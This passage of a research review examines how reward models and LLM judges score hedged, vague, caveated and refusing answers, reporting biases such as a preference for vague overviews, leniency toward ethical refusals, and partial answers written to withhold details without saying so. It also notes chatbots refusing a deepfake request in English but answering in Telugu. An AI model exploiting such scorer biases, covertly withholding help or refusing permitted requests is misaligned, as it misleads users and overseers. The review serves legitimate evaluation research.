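| Hedged correct answer against assertive incorrect answer | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

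This result is compatible with the pointwise one if a judge gives correctness a very large weight and assertiveness a very small one. Such a judge accepts any correct answer it sees alone, however the answer is worded. Between two correct answers, it always picks the more assertive one, because they tie on correctness. Winning 99.7% of such pairs therefore shows that the preference is consistent, but not that it is strong. Measuring its strength requires pairs in which assertiveness conflicts with another criterion. When the hedged answer was correct and the assertive one was wrong, the assertive answer won in only 2 of 1,280 pairs.

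Marking a correct but hedged answer wrong is a more serious failure than preferring the more assertive of two equally correct answers. A chatbot trained on verdicts with the first failure could receive the same reward for a correct but hedged answer as for a false one. The second is not a mistake under the ideal ordering that Fein and colleagues proposed for reward models. Under that ordering, it is a mistake to prefer the assertive version of a wrong answer, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 116 of the 146 pairs of wrong answers where it did not declare a tie.

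The judge could declare a tie, which complicates the tie-breaking explanation. It did so in 89% of the pairs of wrong answers but in only four pairs of correct ones, although the two correct answers matched the reference equally well. It may therefore have counted assertiveness as part of being "more correct". Datta and Baitalik suggest that assertive answers may simply be closer in form to the short reference answers. This could also explain the many ties between wrong answers, since neither answer resembles the reference.

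A tie-breaking preference can still have a large effect when many answers are about equally good. In another experiment by Lee and colleagues, Llama 3 70B compared answers by GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. Both answers, one of them or neither could be correct. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons when neither model's answers had markers, but only 22.8% when its own answers had weakeners. This 36-point drop is more than twice the 16.5 points the same judge lost on EMBER's pairs, where exactly one answer was correct. Many of the new pairs probably had two acceptable answers, so the judge chose by wording more often.

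### What 21 judges notice and what they reward

Both benchmarks used short answers and judges from 2024. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 judges, many of them newer, on 50,013 pairs of ordinary answers from 17 public datasets. The judges chose an overall winner for each pair and, in separate prompts, decided which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, including directness, hedging and calibration. Cao and colleagues kept an attribute judgment only if it stayed the same when the two answers swapped places.

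Any two judges agreed on the winner in 74% of pairs on average, and on the attributes in 88% of comparisons. Even when they chose opposite winners, they agreed 89% of the time on which answer hedged more and 80% of the time on which was more direct. In those pairs, they agreed only 62% of the time on which answer was better calibrated, meaning closer to the right amount of doubt, where chance would give 50%.

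To estimate how much each attribute mattered, the researchers fitted a formula to each judge's choices:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇))

Each d is 1 if answer A has more of an attribute, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if the judge gave no stable verdict. Each weight w measures how strongly an attribute predicts the judge's choice when the others stay the same, and b is a constant. In absolute value, the weight for hedging was 0.57 times the average attribute's weight, compared with 0.81 times for directness, 1.94 for calibration and 3.94 for the correctness of the final answer.

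These figures suggest that hedging itself had little influence on most judges' choices, though they don't show whether it helped or hurt. Calibration clearly helped, and was among the three largest positive weights for nine of the 19 judges that Cao and colleagues fitted using one shared set of attribute judgments. The weight of directness varied about 3.7 times as much between judges as estimation error would explain, so a preference for direct answers in one judge may be weaker or absent in another.

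The study did not hold content fixed, so it cannot isolate the effect of a hedge. This problem shows in its comparison of the attributes with each dataset's own label for the better answer. The more confident answer had that label 65% of the time, and the more hedged answer had it 54% of the time. Both attributes went with better answers even though they seem like opposites, perhaps because fuller answers contain more confident claims and more qualifications.

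Cao and colleagues also had seven people rate 23 pairs, 21 of which they had selected because the judges disagreed. The majority of people agreed with the majority of judges in 54 of 55 attribute comparisons, but on the overall winner they agreed in only 13 of the 22 pairs where the people had a majority. In one example, a user asks for a reminder to buy milk in 30 minutes. One answer explains that a language model has no concept of response time and offers to help set an alarm, while the other promises the reminder. All 21 judges and all seven people found the promise more direct, but it won by only 11 votes to 10 among the judges and 4 to 3 among the people. Because the pairs were few and mostly chosen for disagreement, we can't tell from this study how often people and judges differ in general.

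### How test design changes the result

EMBER and PolyJudge-Uncertain gave judges a reference answer and asked them almost the same yes-or-no question, but only EMBER found a clear penalty for hedging. The two used different judges, questions and hedges. PolyJudge-Uncertain used mild hedges such as "I think" and "probably", while about a fifth of EMBER's weakeners were "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I don't know" or "Seems unlikely". These three phrases can withdraw or reverse the claim, so a judge that rejects the answer may be reading it literally. They could account for much of GPT-4o's 19-point loss, but Lee and colleagues don't report results for individual phrases.

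The pairwise tests also differed. Each of EMBER's main pairs had only one correct answer, so they could not show how a judge chooses between two equally correct ones. PolyJudge-Uncertain included such pairs, but it also gave the judge a reference answer, which made it easy to reject an assertive but wrong answer. Disputed moral questions usually have no reference answer, so a judge's preference about wording could have more influence.

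The rule for counting judgments can affect the results. On matched pairs in *JudgeProfile*, judges agreed on 91% of attribute comparisons and 77% of winners when Cao and colleagues kept only attribute judgments that were stable in both orders. When they used a single reading, agreement was 76.5% on attributes and 76.7% on winners, so it was no longer higher on attributes.

A better test of hedging would use mild hedges, strong hedges, and neutral phrases of the same length to control for added words. It would include pairs of equally good answers and pairs in which one answer has a clear mistake, and it would let the judge declare a tie. Fluent speakers should also read the sentences before the judge does, because a low score caused by a confusing template can look like a penalty for hedging.

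## Vague answers scored above specific ones

An answer can avoid commitment without expressing doubt by being too general to be wrong. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how reward models score such answers. The models chose the vague answer over a specific one in about 61% of pairs, even though reward models usually give lower scores to answers that say "I'm not entirely sure".

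Vagueness was one of five features in the study, along with length, list formatting, technical jargon and excessive agreement with the user (sycophancy). Bharadwaj and colleagues define a vague answer as one that makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. In their example, a user asks about the health benefits of regular exercise. The specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague one is that exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health and enhances well-being. The vague answer contains nothing false but gives the user very little information.

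### Rewriting each answer twice

A researcher could test vagueness by asking a language model to make a specific answer vaguer and change nothing else, but language models change other things anyway. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever feature they asked it to change. If a reward model gives lower scores to answers with typos, the rewritten answer gains points that have nothing to do with vagueness.

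The paper's method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), has the language model rewrite the answer a second time to reverse the change. The researcher then compares the two rewrites and ignores the original. For example, suppose a reward model takes off 1 point for typos and 0.5 points for vagueness.

| Version | Vague? | Typos? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | Yes | 5.0 |
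| First rewrite | Yes | No | 5.5 |
| Second rewrite | No | No | 6.0 |

Comparing the first rewrite with the original would suggest that vagueness earns 0.5 points. Comparing it with the second rewrite gives the correct result, a loss of 0.5 points. If V(y) is the vague rewrite of an answer y, and S(V(y)) is the specific rewrite of that rewrite, the estimated effect of vagueness is

average of r(V(y)) − r(S(V(y)))

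over all the answers in the test.

Reber and colleagues prove that this average is an unbiased estimate under two main assumptions. One is that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction, so that, for example, the language model corrects typos as often when it makes answers specific as when it makes them vague. The other is that a side effect changes the score by the same amount in specific and vague answers.

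Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the original answers and both rewrites. For the vague version, they asked for an overview that sounds comprehensive and covers more aspects without enough detail about any of them. For the specific version, they asked for more depth on the aspect most relevant to the question, at roughly the same length. Because the vague answer covers more topics by design, a reward model that prefers it may be rewarding breadth rather than the lack of detail.

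Formatting may be a bigger problem. In the paper's main example, a question about research on clarification questions, the specific answer is written in paragraphs, while the vague one is mostly a list of eight labeled points. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested list formatting as a separate feature, the reward models scored the more structured answer higher in 89.5% of pairs. GPT-4o may have tended to add lists when making answers vaguer and to remove them when making answers more specific. If so, RATE could not cancel this side effect, because it depended on the direction of the rewrite. Part of the apparent preference for vagueness would then be a preference for lists.

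### How often scorers disagreed with people

The vagueness test used 100 questions about natural language processing research. People had written 78 of them for an existing dataset, KIWI, and the researchers generated the other 22 to cover similar content. They chose scientific questions because these call for precise, detailed answers, so a preference for vagueness would clearly be a flaw.

They scored the pairs with four open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3. They also used three LLM judges: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They prompted the judges only to choose the better response or call a tie, without a rubric that rewarded breadth. Three people compared the answers in each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

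The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the scorer prefers the answer with the feature being tested, here vagueness. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the scorer and the human majority choose differently. For example, if a reward model prefers the vague answer in six of ten pairs and the human majority prefers it in three, their skew rates are 60% and 30%. If both prefer the vague answer in only one pair, they disagree on seven (five where only the model prefers it and two where only the majority does), so the miscalibration rate is 70%. If all three of the majority's vague choices were among the model's six, they would disagree on only three pairs, and the miscalibration rate would be 30% with the same skew rates.

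For vagueness, the four reward models had an average skew of about 61% and a miscalibration rate above 50%, which means they matched the human majority slightly less often than random choice would. People chose the vague answers much less often than the reward models did. The LLM judges also favored vague answers more than people did, and they differed from people most on vagueness and length.

The preference for vagueness may still be slight. With 100 questions, sampling error could move the 61% by about 10 points in either direction. Skew also measures how often the vague answer scores higher, not by how much. The four reward models aren't independent either, since they were all trained on the same 80,000 comparisons published by the Skywork project.

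Three of the paper's authors made the human choices between vague and specific answers because the questions required expertise. For the other four features, Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. The three authors knew what the study was testing and could probably recognize the vague answer, which may have made them more likely to reject it. This could have affected the miscalibration rate but not the reward models' 61% skew.

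The three authors agreed fairly well. In the 98 pairs without ties, an average of 85.7% of the votes were for the majority's choice, which works out to 56 unanimous decisions and 42 decided by two votes to one. An individual author disagreed with the majority about 14% of the time, while the reward models did so more than 50% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the authors, because each author's own vote counted toward the majority, but the difference is large.

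### Where the preference might come from

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalize vague statements less because they are harder to prove false. More generally, they argue that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in their training data. Across the five features, the average correlation between having the feature and being preferred was slightly negative for human labels (−0.12) but positive for a strong reward model's labels (+0.36).

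These averages provide little information about vagueness in particular. The researchers also labeled 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork training data for each feature, using GPT-4o to label vagueness. The table shows how often only one of the two answers had a given feature.

| Feature | Only the chosen answer had it | Only the rejected answer had it |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 44.6% | 51.6% |
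| List formatting | 17.3% | 9.1% |
| Jargon | 16.8% | 14.1% |
| Sycophancy | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| Vagueness | 2.1% | 45.8% |

When only one of the two answers was vague, it was rejected about 22 times as often as it was chosen. The correlation between being vague and being chosen, calculated from these counts, is about −0.5, while the other four correlations are within 0.1 of zero. A reward model that exaggerated this pattern would strongly penalize vagueness. Exaggeration could therefore explain a preference for lists, which were more common in chosen answers, but not a preference for vagueness.

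The vagueness labels may be unreliable. GPT-4o assigned them using a prompt that identified the two responses as "chosen" and "rejected", which may have made it more likely to label the rejected one as vague.

Another possibility is that "vague" covers two kinds of answer. Vague answers in the training data may often have been thin or evasive. In the test, GPT-4o wrote the vague answers as broad overviews meant to sound comprehensive, and these may have looked more like the fuller, better-organized answers that raters had chosen. A reward model could then give the first kind low scores and the second kind high ones. Counting lists in the test pairs and repeating the test with all formatting removed would show how much of the preference comes from layout.

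### Training against vague answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the preference for vague answers by adding counter-examples to the reward models' training. They started with Skywork comparisons in which neither answer was vague. They had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vague, and left the chosen answer unchanged and still labelled as better. They then trained the reward models further on 1,000 of these pairs so that they would score the vague answer lower.

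They did the same for each of the other features. The table shows the change in percentage points after training on each feature, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
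| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | 4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | 3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The bias toward vague answers shrank the most. The reward models now chose the vague answer in about 31% of pairs, half as often as before, and their average RewardBench scores hardly changed. When the researchers trained against length, jargon and vagueness together, the skew toward vagueness fell to 38.5% and the miscalibration rate for vagueness fell by 17.9 points.

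The method can overcorrect a reward model. The original models already favored lists about as much as people did, so training against lists moved them further from human preferences. The increases in miscalibration for lists and sycophancy are within the margin of error, but they show why a developer should compare a reward model's preferences with people's before trying to correct it.

The repair may also work somewhat less well than the vagueness result suggests. GPT-4o wrote the vague answers for both training and testing, using the same rewriting instruction. The reward models could have learned to recognize the style of those rewrites, such as their typical headings or stock phrases, without learning much about vagueness in general. Testing the repaired models on vague answers written by people would show whether this happened.

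### Why vagueness can win where doubt loses

The reward models' preference for vague answers and their penalty for tentative wording could both come from favoring confident, wide-ranging text. Such a model could reward the vague answer about exercise, which makes four claims without expressing doubt about any of them, and penalize "I'm not sure, maybe it's Paris", which expresses doubt about a specific claim.

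The same contrast can arise with moral questions. A chatbot asked about the factory owner who locked the fire exits could reply, "I think he probably did wrong." It could also reply that the case involves fire safety, the protection of property, the duties of managers and the role of inspectors, all of which shaped conditions at the factory. This overview sounds more authoritative than the tentative verdict, but it doesn't say whether the owner did wrong. A reward model might favor the overview if its preferences on factual and technical questions carried over to this case.

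We don't know whether these results would carry over to moral questions. All 100 questions in the vagueness test were about language-processing research, where the better answer had more technical depth. A moral verdict is specific in a different sense, because it takes a side, and it can be very short. "Yes, he did wrong" has less detail than an overview of both sides, so a reward model that favors detail could score the overview higher for that reason alone. A test on moral questions would need to compare overviews with equally long answers that reach a verdict.

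### A reward for quantified uncertainty

Researchers can also search for preferences without choosing the features in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to explain a reward model's choices. The explainer receives two answers, labeled by which scored higher, and lists features that might account for the difference. Another language model then adds each feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the addition raises the first answer's score and the removal lowers the second's.

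He and colleagues used these results to train the explainers further. On new pairs, 38–48% of the final explanations passed, depending on the explainer and the reward model. If each edit had been equally likely to raise or lower the score, about 25% would have passed. Requiring success in both directions also guards against some rewriting errors. For example, if the rewriter polished every answer it edited, the polish would tend to raise the score even after a removal, and the explanation would fail.

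One of the reward models was RM-Mistral-7B. To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs and, where the reward model disagreed with the human label, kept the explanations that passed both tests. GPT-5.5 then filtered these explanations and grouped them into six suspected biases. Two concern certainty and seem to point in opposite directions. "Assertive decisiveness" is wording that is firmer than the content justifies. "Credibility through quantified uncertainty" means adding precise ranges or caveats that make an answer seem better calibrated.

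He and colleagues illustrate both with a question about how accurate an updated model will be. The original answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy." The assertive version changes "can" to "should". The quantified version adds roughly 80–90% confidence that the observed performance will stay close to this estimate. That figure gives an impression of rigor, but nothing in the user's question supports it.

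The two biases can be reconciled. A confidence of 80–90% is high, and Leng and colleagues had already found that reward models preferred high confidence numbers to low ones. "I'm 30% confident" also quantifies uncertainty, but the illustration gives no reason to expect RM-Mistral-7B to reward it. The finding looks more like a preference for precise, reassuring statements about uncertainty than a preference for doubt.

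"Scope broadening", another of the six, means mentioning related uses or topics beyond what the user asked about. The vague answers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were broad in a similar way, so this is some evidence that a different reward model also gives broader answers higher scores. The evidence isn't fully independent, because the explainers' training data included pairs from that study.

A separate analysis of 100 pairs produced a list of 15 general preferences for RM-Mistral-7B. These include answering plainly and immediately, but also mentioning uncertainty, missing information or false premises before giving a definite answer. The model may therefore reward both directness and some forms of caution, depending on the question. Neither list gives effect sizes, so they can't show which preference would outweigh the other when two conflict.

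A second reward model, a small one from the Skywork series, scored two answers to "Why can cattle fly?" The first began by stating that cattle cannot fly, then explained why, and scored 7.1. The second, an edited version of the first, gave almost the same explanation but left the conclusion until the end of its second sentence, and scored 5.8. This is a single example and the wording also changed slightly, but it suggests that a reward model can give a higher score to an answer that opens with its verdict, even when both answers reach the same one.

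He and colleagues also tried to remove the suspected biases by adding them to rejected answers and training the reward models further, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues had done. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on RewardHackBench, a benchmark of superficial and misleading answers, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so additional training of any kind may account for much of the gain.

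This repair poses a particular risk for stated uncertainty. He et al. kept a new training pair only if the rejected answer had the suspected bias and the chosen one did not. None of the new pairs therefore had a better answer with a justified range or caveat, so the reward model could learn to penalize justified figures as well as invented ones. Leng et al. avoided this risk by putting both high and low confidence numbers on good and bad answers alike.

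## Refusals, caveats and partial answers to sensitive requests

A vague answer to a question about language-processing research is simply a poor one, but a vague answer about how to recover deleted messages from a phone may also withhold steps that a snooper could use. A chatbot can also hold back by refusing, suggesting a safer topic or attaching a warning. Researchers have compared how users and automated scorers rate these replies, and the clearest difference is that LLM judges penalize refusals on ethical grounds less than users do.

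### Five response strategies

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) assembled 45 questions that look harmless but could have a good or bad motive behind them. One is about the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone. The benign motive is to help a relative who deleted them by accident, and the malicious one is to expose another person's private conversations. GPT-4o wrote five responses to each question, one for each strategy in the table. The examples here are illustrations, not responses from the study.

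| Strategy | What the chatbot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without a reason | I can't answer that. |
| Explanation-based refusal | Declines and gives a reason | I can't help with that, because it could expose someone's private messages. |
| Redirection | Declines but offers something related | I can't give you steps for that, but I can explain how phone backups work. |
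| Partial compliance | Seems to cooperate but leaves out the specifics | Recovery usually depends on the phone, its settings and how much time has passed. |
| Full compliance | Answers completely | Find the latest backup from before the messages disappeared, then restore it. |

In this study, partial compliance means giving a vague answer. The prompt instructed GPT-4o to discuss general principles without actionable details, and never to mention that it was withholding information. None of the five strategies gives a full answer with a caveat, so the study can't show how scorers treat caveats.

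### What users preferred

Zheng and colleagues recruited 480 people through Prolific to rate responses to 20 of the questions. Each person asked four simulated chatbots two questions each, one with a benign motive and one with a malicious one. Each chatbot answered one question fully and used one of the four remaining strategies for the other. This produced 1,920 ratings of full answers and 480 of each of the other strategies.

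Participants rated each response on several 7-point scales. The averages below come from adding the paper's regression coefficients to its baseline for full compliance.

| Strategy | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.96 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.11 | 5.34 | 3.41 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 4.25 | 4.57 |
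| Explanation-based refusal | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.61 |
| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 3.60 | 5.15 |

Participants liked full answers best and partial compliance second. Partial compliance lowered satisfaction by 1.4 points relative to a full answer, and a direct refusal lowered it by 3.5. Explaining the refusal reduced that loss by about 0.8 points. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a separate user experiment, also found that explanations helped. When refusals were infrequent, average satisfaction with them was 1.23 without an explanation and 1.91 with one. Users were still more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals.

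The motive explained surprisingly little of the variation in participants' ratings of ethical appropriateness, 0.04%, compared with about 22% for the response strategy. However, participants were only playing a role, and the questions were mild. A person who asks how vaccines work and gets a refusal will probably find the refusal absurd, whatever motive the researchers have assigned.

Zheng and colleagues also report that participants with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than those with benign motives, but their regression doesn't support this. It estimates separate effects for the strategy, the motive, and whether the response suited the motive, but the first two completely determine the third, so the individual coefficients have no unique values. The sum of the coefficients for each group is still meaningful. These sums show that satisfaction with direct refusals was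 about 0.7 points higher among participants with malicious motives, while satisfaction with partial compliance was almost the same for both motives.

### How reward models ranked the strategies

The researchers then scored all five strategies with five open reward models: two from the Skywork series, two from the QRM series, and one from the Tulu project at the Allen Institute for AI. They also had GPT-4o grade each response from −3 to 3 on how appropriate and helpful it was and how well it balanced safety with usefulness. They gave all six scorers the questions with no motive, with the benign motive and with the malicious one. The test also included 440 requests from CASE-Bench, a dataset of requests that look harmful but can be harmless in context.

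The scorers often ranked partial compliance lowest of the four strategies that withhold something, although users liked it best of the four. Several scorers ranked direct refusals first when the motive was malicious. The paper presents these results as rankings and charts of standardized scores, and gives no numerical gap to compare with users' two-point preference for partial compliance over direct refusal.

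The results also varied with the user's motive and the reward model. On the 45 harmless-looking questions, most reward models favored full and partial compliance when the motive was benign, and the two kinds of outright refusal when it was malicious. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that partial compliance was often the least favored refusal strategy under all conditions. On the harmful-looking requests, the Tulu model and one QRM model ranked full answers first regardless of motive, while the other reward models ranked them lower.

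Some of the disagreement between reward models and users is about whether to help at all. When someone says they want to expose private conversations, a reward model that ranks a refusal first is probably doing what its developers wanted. User satisfaction is a poor standard here, since people playing a snooper will be happier with the instructions. It is harder to explain why reward models rank partial compliance low, since it also withholds the instructions and users mind it much less than a refusal. But Zheng and colleagues collected user ratings only for the harmless-looking questions, so the study doesn't show what people would think of partial answers to the CASE-Bench requests.

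The low rank of partial answers can also be reconciled with the preference for vague answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. Their vague answers were broad overviews, whereas GPT-4o wrote the partial answers to be limited or incomplete. The comparisons also differ, and a reward model could rank a partial answer below a refusal but above a specific answer.

### Ethical refusals in Chatbot Arena

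Chatbot Arena is a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer or a tie. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, used 49,938 of these comparisons, each with only one prompt. He had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs of answers, with the option of a tie.

Pasch trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labeled answers and used it to sort the responses into five kinds. Ethical refusals are based on harm, legality or morality, while technical refusals are based on a limitation such as having no access to current news. Disclaimers include a similar concern or limitation but still answer at least part of the question ("I'm not a medical professional, but ..."), which makes them close to what this report calls caveats. The classifier's accuracy was 88%.

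The first three columns of figures below show how often each kind of answer won. The last three show the estimated percentage-point change in win rate compared with an ordinary answer, after adjusting for the answers' length and similarity to the prompt, and for the kind of answer the opponent gave.

| Kind of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Adjusted, users | Adjusted, GPT-4o | Adjusted, Llama 3 70B |
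|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36% | 46% | 50% | – | – | – |
| Ethical caveat | 38% | 46% | 49% | −6 | −5 | −11 |
| Technical caveat | 30% | 43% | 44% | −9 | −6 | −12 |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 31% | 27% | −32 | −12 | −23 |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 27% | 24% | −20 | −20 | −29 |

Ethical refusals won almost four times as often with GPT-4o as with users. Pasch calls the judges' greater leniency toward these refusals a "moderation bias". The term doesn't mean that judges prefer refusals to answers, since ethical refusals still lost more often than they won with both judges.

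The raw win rates exaggerate this leniency, because the judges declared fewer ties than users did. If both chatbots refuse, a user may call it a tie while a judge picks one of them, which counts as a win for a refusal. Users declared ties in 41% of comparisons with an ethical refusal and 39% of those with a technical one, so the difference in ties should have raised the judges' win rates by similar amounts for both. GPT-4o's win rate was 23 points above the users' for ethical refusals and 11 points above for technical ones. Ties could therefore account for about half of the raw difference on ethical refusals, but probably not all of it.

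In the adjusted figures too, users penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both judges penalized technical refusals more. Pasch suggests that the judges' training made them favor signs of ethical caution, but he acknowledges that the study can't identify the cause. The two kinds of refusal also respond to different prompts. A judge could penalize ethical refusals less without favoring ethical language, because declining to help with something illegal may be the better answer, while declining to give the news is merely unhelpful.

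*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), an earlier analysis of the Arena data, found that users rated refusals more favorably when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as a request involving illegal content, or when the refusal was detailed and fitted the context. Comparing users and judges separately on harmless and harmful prompts would show whether judges are lenient toward ethical refusals even when there is no good reason to refuse.

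Users and both judges disagreed less about ethical caveats. All three chose caveated answers about as often as ordinary ones, and after adjustment all three penalized them by 5 to 11 points. Caveated answers may have been longer or been compared with refusals more often, which would explain why their raw win rates were no lower. The study compares existing answers that differ in more than the caveat, so it can't isolate the caveat's effect, but it gives no sign that either judge rewards ethical caveats.

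Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs of real conversations with 15 language models to measure what people do after a refusal, which votes don't record. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt but answers a nearly identical one, partly by chance. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message in each case, adjusting for the prompt's content and its moderation score. The estimates were precise enough for 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect.

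This method controls for the prompt better than the Arena comparison does, but another message is an ambiguous sign of satisfaction because users may stop after a complete answer or try again after a refusal. Kireyev attributes the panel's one sizable positive estimate to users who retried. He notes that the same approach could measure the effect of hedging, which would provide behavioral evidence about caveats.

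### Comparing factual questions with sensitive ones

Reward models penalize "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a factual answer, and several rank refusals highly on sensitive requests. One might conclude from these results that reward models penalize uncertainty about facts but reward caveats on sensitive subjects. The table compares the evidence by model family. The factual figures for the two judges come from the EMBER benchmark's pairwise test, and those for the reward models come from Fein and colleagues.

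| Scorers | Loss of accuracy when the correct factual answer is hedged | Result on sensitive requests |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward models | 23–31 points (V2 models built on Llama and Qwen) | Ranked full answers to harmful-looking requests lower than Tulu did (v0.2 models built on Llama and Gemma) |
| Allen Institute for AI reward models | 23 points (Llama 8B) | Ranked full answers to harmful-looking requests first (Tulu 2.5 13B) |
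| GPT-4o as judge | 5 points | Win rate 5 points lower with an ethical caveat, 12 points lower with an ethical refusal |
| Llama 3 70B as judge | 16.5 points | Win rate 11 points lower with an ethical caveat, 23 points lower with an ethical refusal |

The results in the table don't support the second half of the claim, because Zheng and colleagues didn't test answers with caveats. A reward model that ranks a refusal like "I can't answer that" highly might not favor an answer with a caveat, such as "Restore the latest backup, but ask the phone's owner first."

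The sensitive and factual tests also cover different reward models. The closest match is a Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B, which is version 0.2 in the sensitive test and V2 in the factual one. V2 might rank refusals differently from version 0.2.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses the Skywork V2 model to train a chatbot. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of that model's score and a score from GPT-5-mini, which encourages the chatbot not to refuse. The researchers apparently wanted to discourage refusals more than the Skywork model did alone, but the experiment doesn't show how that model scores a caveat or a refusal. The paper also has a five-grade scale of refusal severity that puts "hedging or limited compliance" one grade worse than a direct answer. A judge following that scale would penalize caveats because it was instructed to.

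GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B are the only scorers in the table with results for both hedges on factual questions and caveats on sensitive ones, and they seem to penalize both. The penalties are similar in size, but this may be a coincidence, because EMBER measures loss of accuracy and Pasch measures differences in win rate.

No published study appears to score answers to both factual and sensitive questions with the same reward model and the same edit. The supposed reversal is therefore inferred from studies that differ in their prompts, edits and model versions. A direct test could add the same sentence of doubt and the same caveat to answers to both kinds of question, then score all the versions with a single reward model.

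### Caution or withheld content

A reward model could also favor cautious replies to sensitive requests because of what they leave out. Suppose someone asks how to read a partner's messages. One reply gives the steps, and the other gives only a privacy warning. If the second reply scores higher, the reason may be that it omits the steps, and the warning may make no difference.

To separate the effect of leaving out the steps from the effect of adding a warning, researchers need to score four versions of the reply, containing the steps, the warning, both or neither. A hypothetical reward model might give 1 point to both versions with the steps and 4 points to both versions without them. The reply with only the warning would then score 3 points higher than the reply with only the steps, even though adding the warning never changes the score.

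The effect of changing the motive in *Let Them Down Easy!* fits this explanation. The responses stayed the same, but most reward models moved from favoring answers to favoring refusals when the motive was malicious. A general preference for cautious wording would have favored the same responses under both motives. Direct refusals also contain no expressions of doubt or warnings, so neither can explain their high rank.

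Withholding the content can't be the whole explanation, though. Partial compliance also leaves out the actionable details, yet the reward models often ranked it below open refusals. They may reward an explicit statement that the chatbot won't help, or they may score the partial answer as a poor attempt to comply. Adding "I won't go into specifics" to the partial answers and scoring them again would help distinguish these possibilities.

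In one example, a judge also seems to have given credit for the caution itself. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a request for ways to run a deepfake advertisement featuring a brand's spokesperson without permission. Two chatbots refused the request in English but answered it in Telugu. One of the Telugu answers listed the steps and ended with a short section on ethical considerations. The LLM judge accepted this answer and cited the ethics discussion as its reason, although the chatbot had withheld nothing. This is a single case, and a judge's stated reason may not be what determined its verdict. Scoring the same answer without the ethics section would have shown whether it made the difference.

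## Tentative, balanced and direct answers to moral questions

When a reward model favors a cautious reply to a user who asks for someone's private messages, it may only be responding to the absence of dangerous instructions. Direct answers to most questions about whether an act was wrong contain no such instructions, so these questions better test for a preference for caution itself. Three recent benchmarks cover parts of the problem. One compares confident and tentative versions of the same opinion, one compares opposing verdicts, and one lists what experts think a good moral answer should contain. None compares a verdict with a both-sides answer while keeping the rest of the content the same, which would take a separate experiment.

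### The same opinion, stated confidently or tentatively

Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, tested whether scorers can adapt to a user's values and preferred style. They took 24 statements from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, and matched each to a similar question someone had asked a chatbot. The subjects include abortion, homosexuality, religion and national pride, so only some of the questions are moral. GPT-4o wrote two replies to each question, leaning opposite ways on the survey statement. The researchers then had each reply rewritten in versions that contrasted in length, reading difficulty, warmth and confidence.

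To vary confidence, the rewriting prompt called for one version with phrases such as "certainly" and "without doubt", and another with some self-doubt and phrases such as "perhaps" and "I think". Both had to keep all the original ideas. The hedge rate was 0.069 in the tentative versions and 0.003 in the confident ones. If this is a rate per word, the tentative versions had about seven hedges per hundred words. When both versions take the same stance, they are close to a content-controlled pair.

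The six scorers were two Skywork reward models and four LLM judges: GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. To find their default preferences, Ghate and colleagues gave them the pairs without any information about the user.

The paper's results section names only GPT-4.1-Mini as preferring confident answers, but its discussion says that five of the six scorers leaned toward verbose and confident ones. Both could be true if most of these leanings were not statistically significant. The "five of six" may also refer mainly to length, since only Gemini preferred shorter answers. Neither passage mentions a scorer that preferred tentative answers.

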